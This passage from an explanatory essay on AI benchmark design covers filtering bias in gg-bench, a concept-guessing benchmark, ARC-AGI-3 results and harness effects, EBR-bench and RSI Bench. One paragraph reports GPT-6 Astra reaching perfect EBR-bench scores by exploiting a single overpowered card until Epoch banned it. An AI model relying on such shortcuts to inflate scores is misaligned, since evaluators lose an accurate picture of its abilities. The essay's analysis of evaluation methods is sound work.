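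Some games might be impossible to win against a well-trained opponent. To rule this out, Verma and colleagues compared versions of the program saved at different points in its training. They kept a game only if one version beat another more than 80% of the time, and used the losing version as the opponent. Together with earlier filters, which removed games that crashed, never ended or had too many possible moves, this left only 126 of the 1,000 games.

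In early results, ordinary language models won between 7.4% of matches (Llama 3.3 70B) and 9.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Reasoning models did better, winning 31.1% (o3-mini), 32.5% (DeepSeek-R1) and 36.3% (o1). These models are now old, so the figures don't indicate how current ones would do.

The margins of error illustrate the variance formula. Verma and colleagues report a win rate for o1 of 36.3%, plus or minus 6.0 points. If they had treated all 3,780 matches as independent, the margin would have been about 1.5 points. The larger margin is what we would expect if they used the game as the unit of analysis, and it implies that o1's win rate had a standard deviation of about 34 points across games. That is more than the 25 points assumed in the example above, so an estimate from only ten games would have been very imprecise.

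The filters also changed what the benchmark covers. Number games rose from 20.3% of the collection to 36.7%, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. Roughly 23% of the number games survived, but only about 4% of the combat games did. Verma and colleagues suggest that number games are the easiest to implement, and that the conditions for winning a fight are harder to describe and code. Short games and games that a small program can learn in a million steps were also more likely to pass the filters. The surviving games are therefore not a fair sample even of the games o1 invented.

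A model may also have an advantage on games it invented. The rulebooks reflect o1's concept of a game and use its wording, and o1 had the highest score. Its lead over DeepSeek-R1 was under 4 points, which is within the margins of error, so this is only weak evidence of bias. A better test would have several models invent games and then play all of them, to see whether each model does best on its own games.

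Another risk is that the code doesn't match the rules. Verma and colleagues checked ten of the 126 games by hand and found all ten correct, but the sample is small. Even if a fifth of the games were faulty, ten chosen at random would all be correct about one time in ten.

gg-bench makes new families cheap, which helps with the sampling problem. It does little about selection, because every game still has fixed rules, a list of legal moves and a clear winner.

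### Specialist knowledge and simulated workplaces

Cheng, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Query Your Way Out*, tried to add knowledge that a formal puzzle lacks. Their pipeline filters 6.4 million Wikipedia titles down to specialist concepts, then picks 120 from each of eight fields, including human disease, physics and philosophy. The model must identify a hidden concept by asking up to 15 multiple-choice questions, much as a doctor narrows down a diagnosis. In one example, the hidden concept is reticular dysgenesis, a rare immune disorder.

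No program can compute the answers to such questions, so another language model, DeepSeek V3, reads the Wikipedia article and gives the feedback. GPT-5 did best, identifying 33.4% of the concepts. When Cheng and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for the feedback instead, the models' scores shifted but their order hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96), so the order seems more reliable than the scores. The pipeline can also work from other documents, and Cheng and colleagues used it to make 480 puzzles about chip-design software.

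This widens the subject matter greatly, but the goal is still to name one correct concept. The pipeline also favours obscure concepts, since it keeps only the 5 to 10 that a language model judges hardest in each batch of about 150. A model could be very useful to a doctor without recognising the rarest diseases.

Generated agent environments extend coverage to tool use and long sequences of actions, which a word problem can't test. A program can build a small simulated workplace, such as a shop with customers, stock and orders, along with tools for changing the records. At the end, the verifier compares the records with the goal, so the agent can take any route that works. CrossEnv's tasks span several environments, so they also require an agent to combine what it has learned in each.

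The selection problem remains, because the program must be able to check whether the goal was met. It can check whether a refund followed written rules, but whether to make an exception for a loyal customer is a matter of judgement. The sampling problem can also return in a less obvious form, because a thousand simulated shops with different stock and customers are still one task family if the same few procedures solve every request.

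### Learning an unfamiliar game

Some researchers have gone back to writing tasks by hand to test whether a model can learn a new task while doing it, which few generators cover. ARC-AGI-3, the third in the series that began with the ARC grid puzzles, is a set of interactive games without instructions. The player has to explore and work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark's creators tested about 500 members of the public to measure human performance.

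Leading models have now all but saturated it. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists these scores, in per cent, for models released between September and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5 | 89.2 | 35.0 |
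| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |

The lower half of the table shows that it is risky to predict one kind of performance from another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 and differ by about 2 points on ARC-AGI-2, but are 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Sonnet on both sets of grid puzzles but scores less than half as much on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Skill at finding the rule in a finished set of examples evidently doesn't guarantee skill at finding rules by exploring.

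Part of these gaps may come from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with a standard harness that kept only the notes the model chose to write. It scored up to 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra with the second harness used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

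Improving a harness on some games doesn't necessarily help on others. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models revised agent harnesses. After 2,025 evaluations, the average gain on held-out games was 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4).

ARC Prize does not present the near-perfect scores as proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games are deterministic, have closed-ended goals and don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". Generated tasks have much the same limits, so writing tasks by hand doesn't automatically remove them.

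Epoch AI's EBR-bench uses a richer task. Models play the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. They have to build a deck of cards, manage their resources and take notes on what they have learned. An attempt takes an experienced person two to four hours. Models get ten attempts, and only the better of the last two counts. The maximum score is 21 objectives.

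When the benchmark came out, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models showed little sign of learning. Their scores stayed roughly flat over up to 30 attempts, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. The models tried few decks, and even a guide by an experienced player raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

That conclusion held for a few months. According to Epoch AI's author page for *Benjamin Ou*, GPT-6 Astra then achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page explains that the card let players bypass much of the strategy the test was meant to measure, so Epoch banned it. The best human player had used the same card. Finding it was legitimate play but a poor measure of broad learning, much like finding a shortcut in a generated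 test. Leading models now do better on average than the median person Epoch tested, and occasionally match the best.

Epoch separates learning from initial skill by comparing a model's score after ten attempts with its score in a separate run of only two. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts.

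The comparison with people is rough because only 13 participants completed the human study. An outside audit found that EBR-bench "may measure continual learning", but that its note-taking setup probably prevents models from showing their full ability, which would mean the scores underestimate what models can learn.

EBR-bench is much deeper than a typical generated puzzle, but it is a single game. F in the formula is therefore 1, and researchers can't estimate the variation between families from one family. Running each model five times shows how consistently it plays *Earthborne Rangers*, but not how well it would learn another game, let alone a job. gg-bench has the opposite weakness, because it has 126 games but they are shallow. A generator that could produce a hundred games as rich as *Earthborne Rangers* would be a much stronger test, but someone would have to check each game for overpowered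 cards or similar flaws.

### From games to paid work

The most direct check is to give models real work. Epoch tested whether six models could automate 11 tasks from its own office, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result for newer models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead its index of general capability and had scored 100% and 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3.

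This shows that near-perfect scores on a test of unfamiliar games don't establish that a model can replace an employee. The models may still have been useful, since work below an employee's standard can save time. The tasks came from one small research organisation, which also judged the results.

Unclear goals can't be the only obstacle, because models also have room to improve on practical tasks that a program can score. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested models on 45 AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster. About 60 researchers wrote the tasks, and each task has a working baseline and a best possible score. An agent is scored on how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score it closes on a hidden test. If the baseline solves 11% of problems, the agent solves 74% and the best possible score is 100%, the agent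 has closed (74 − 11)/(100 − 11), or 71%, of the gap.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best on RSI Bench, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on the tasks about pretraining. These figures are not comparable with Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3, because people have solved every ARC-AGI-3 game, while the best possible score in RSI Bench may be something like zero loss, which no researcher could reach either. To measure how far the models are from human performance, Yi and Gosai would need results from skilled people on the same 45 tasks.
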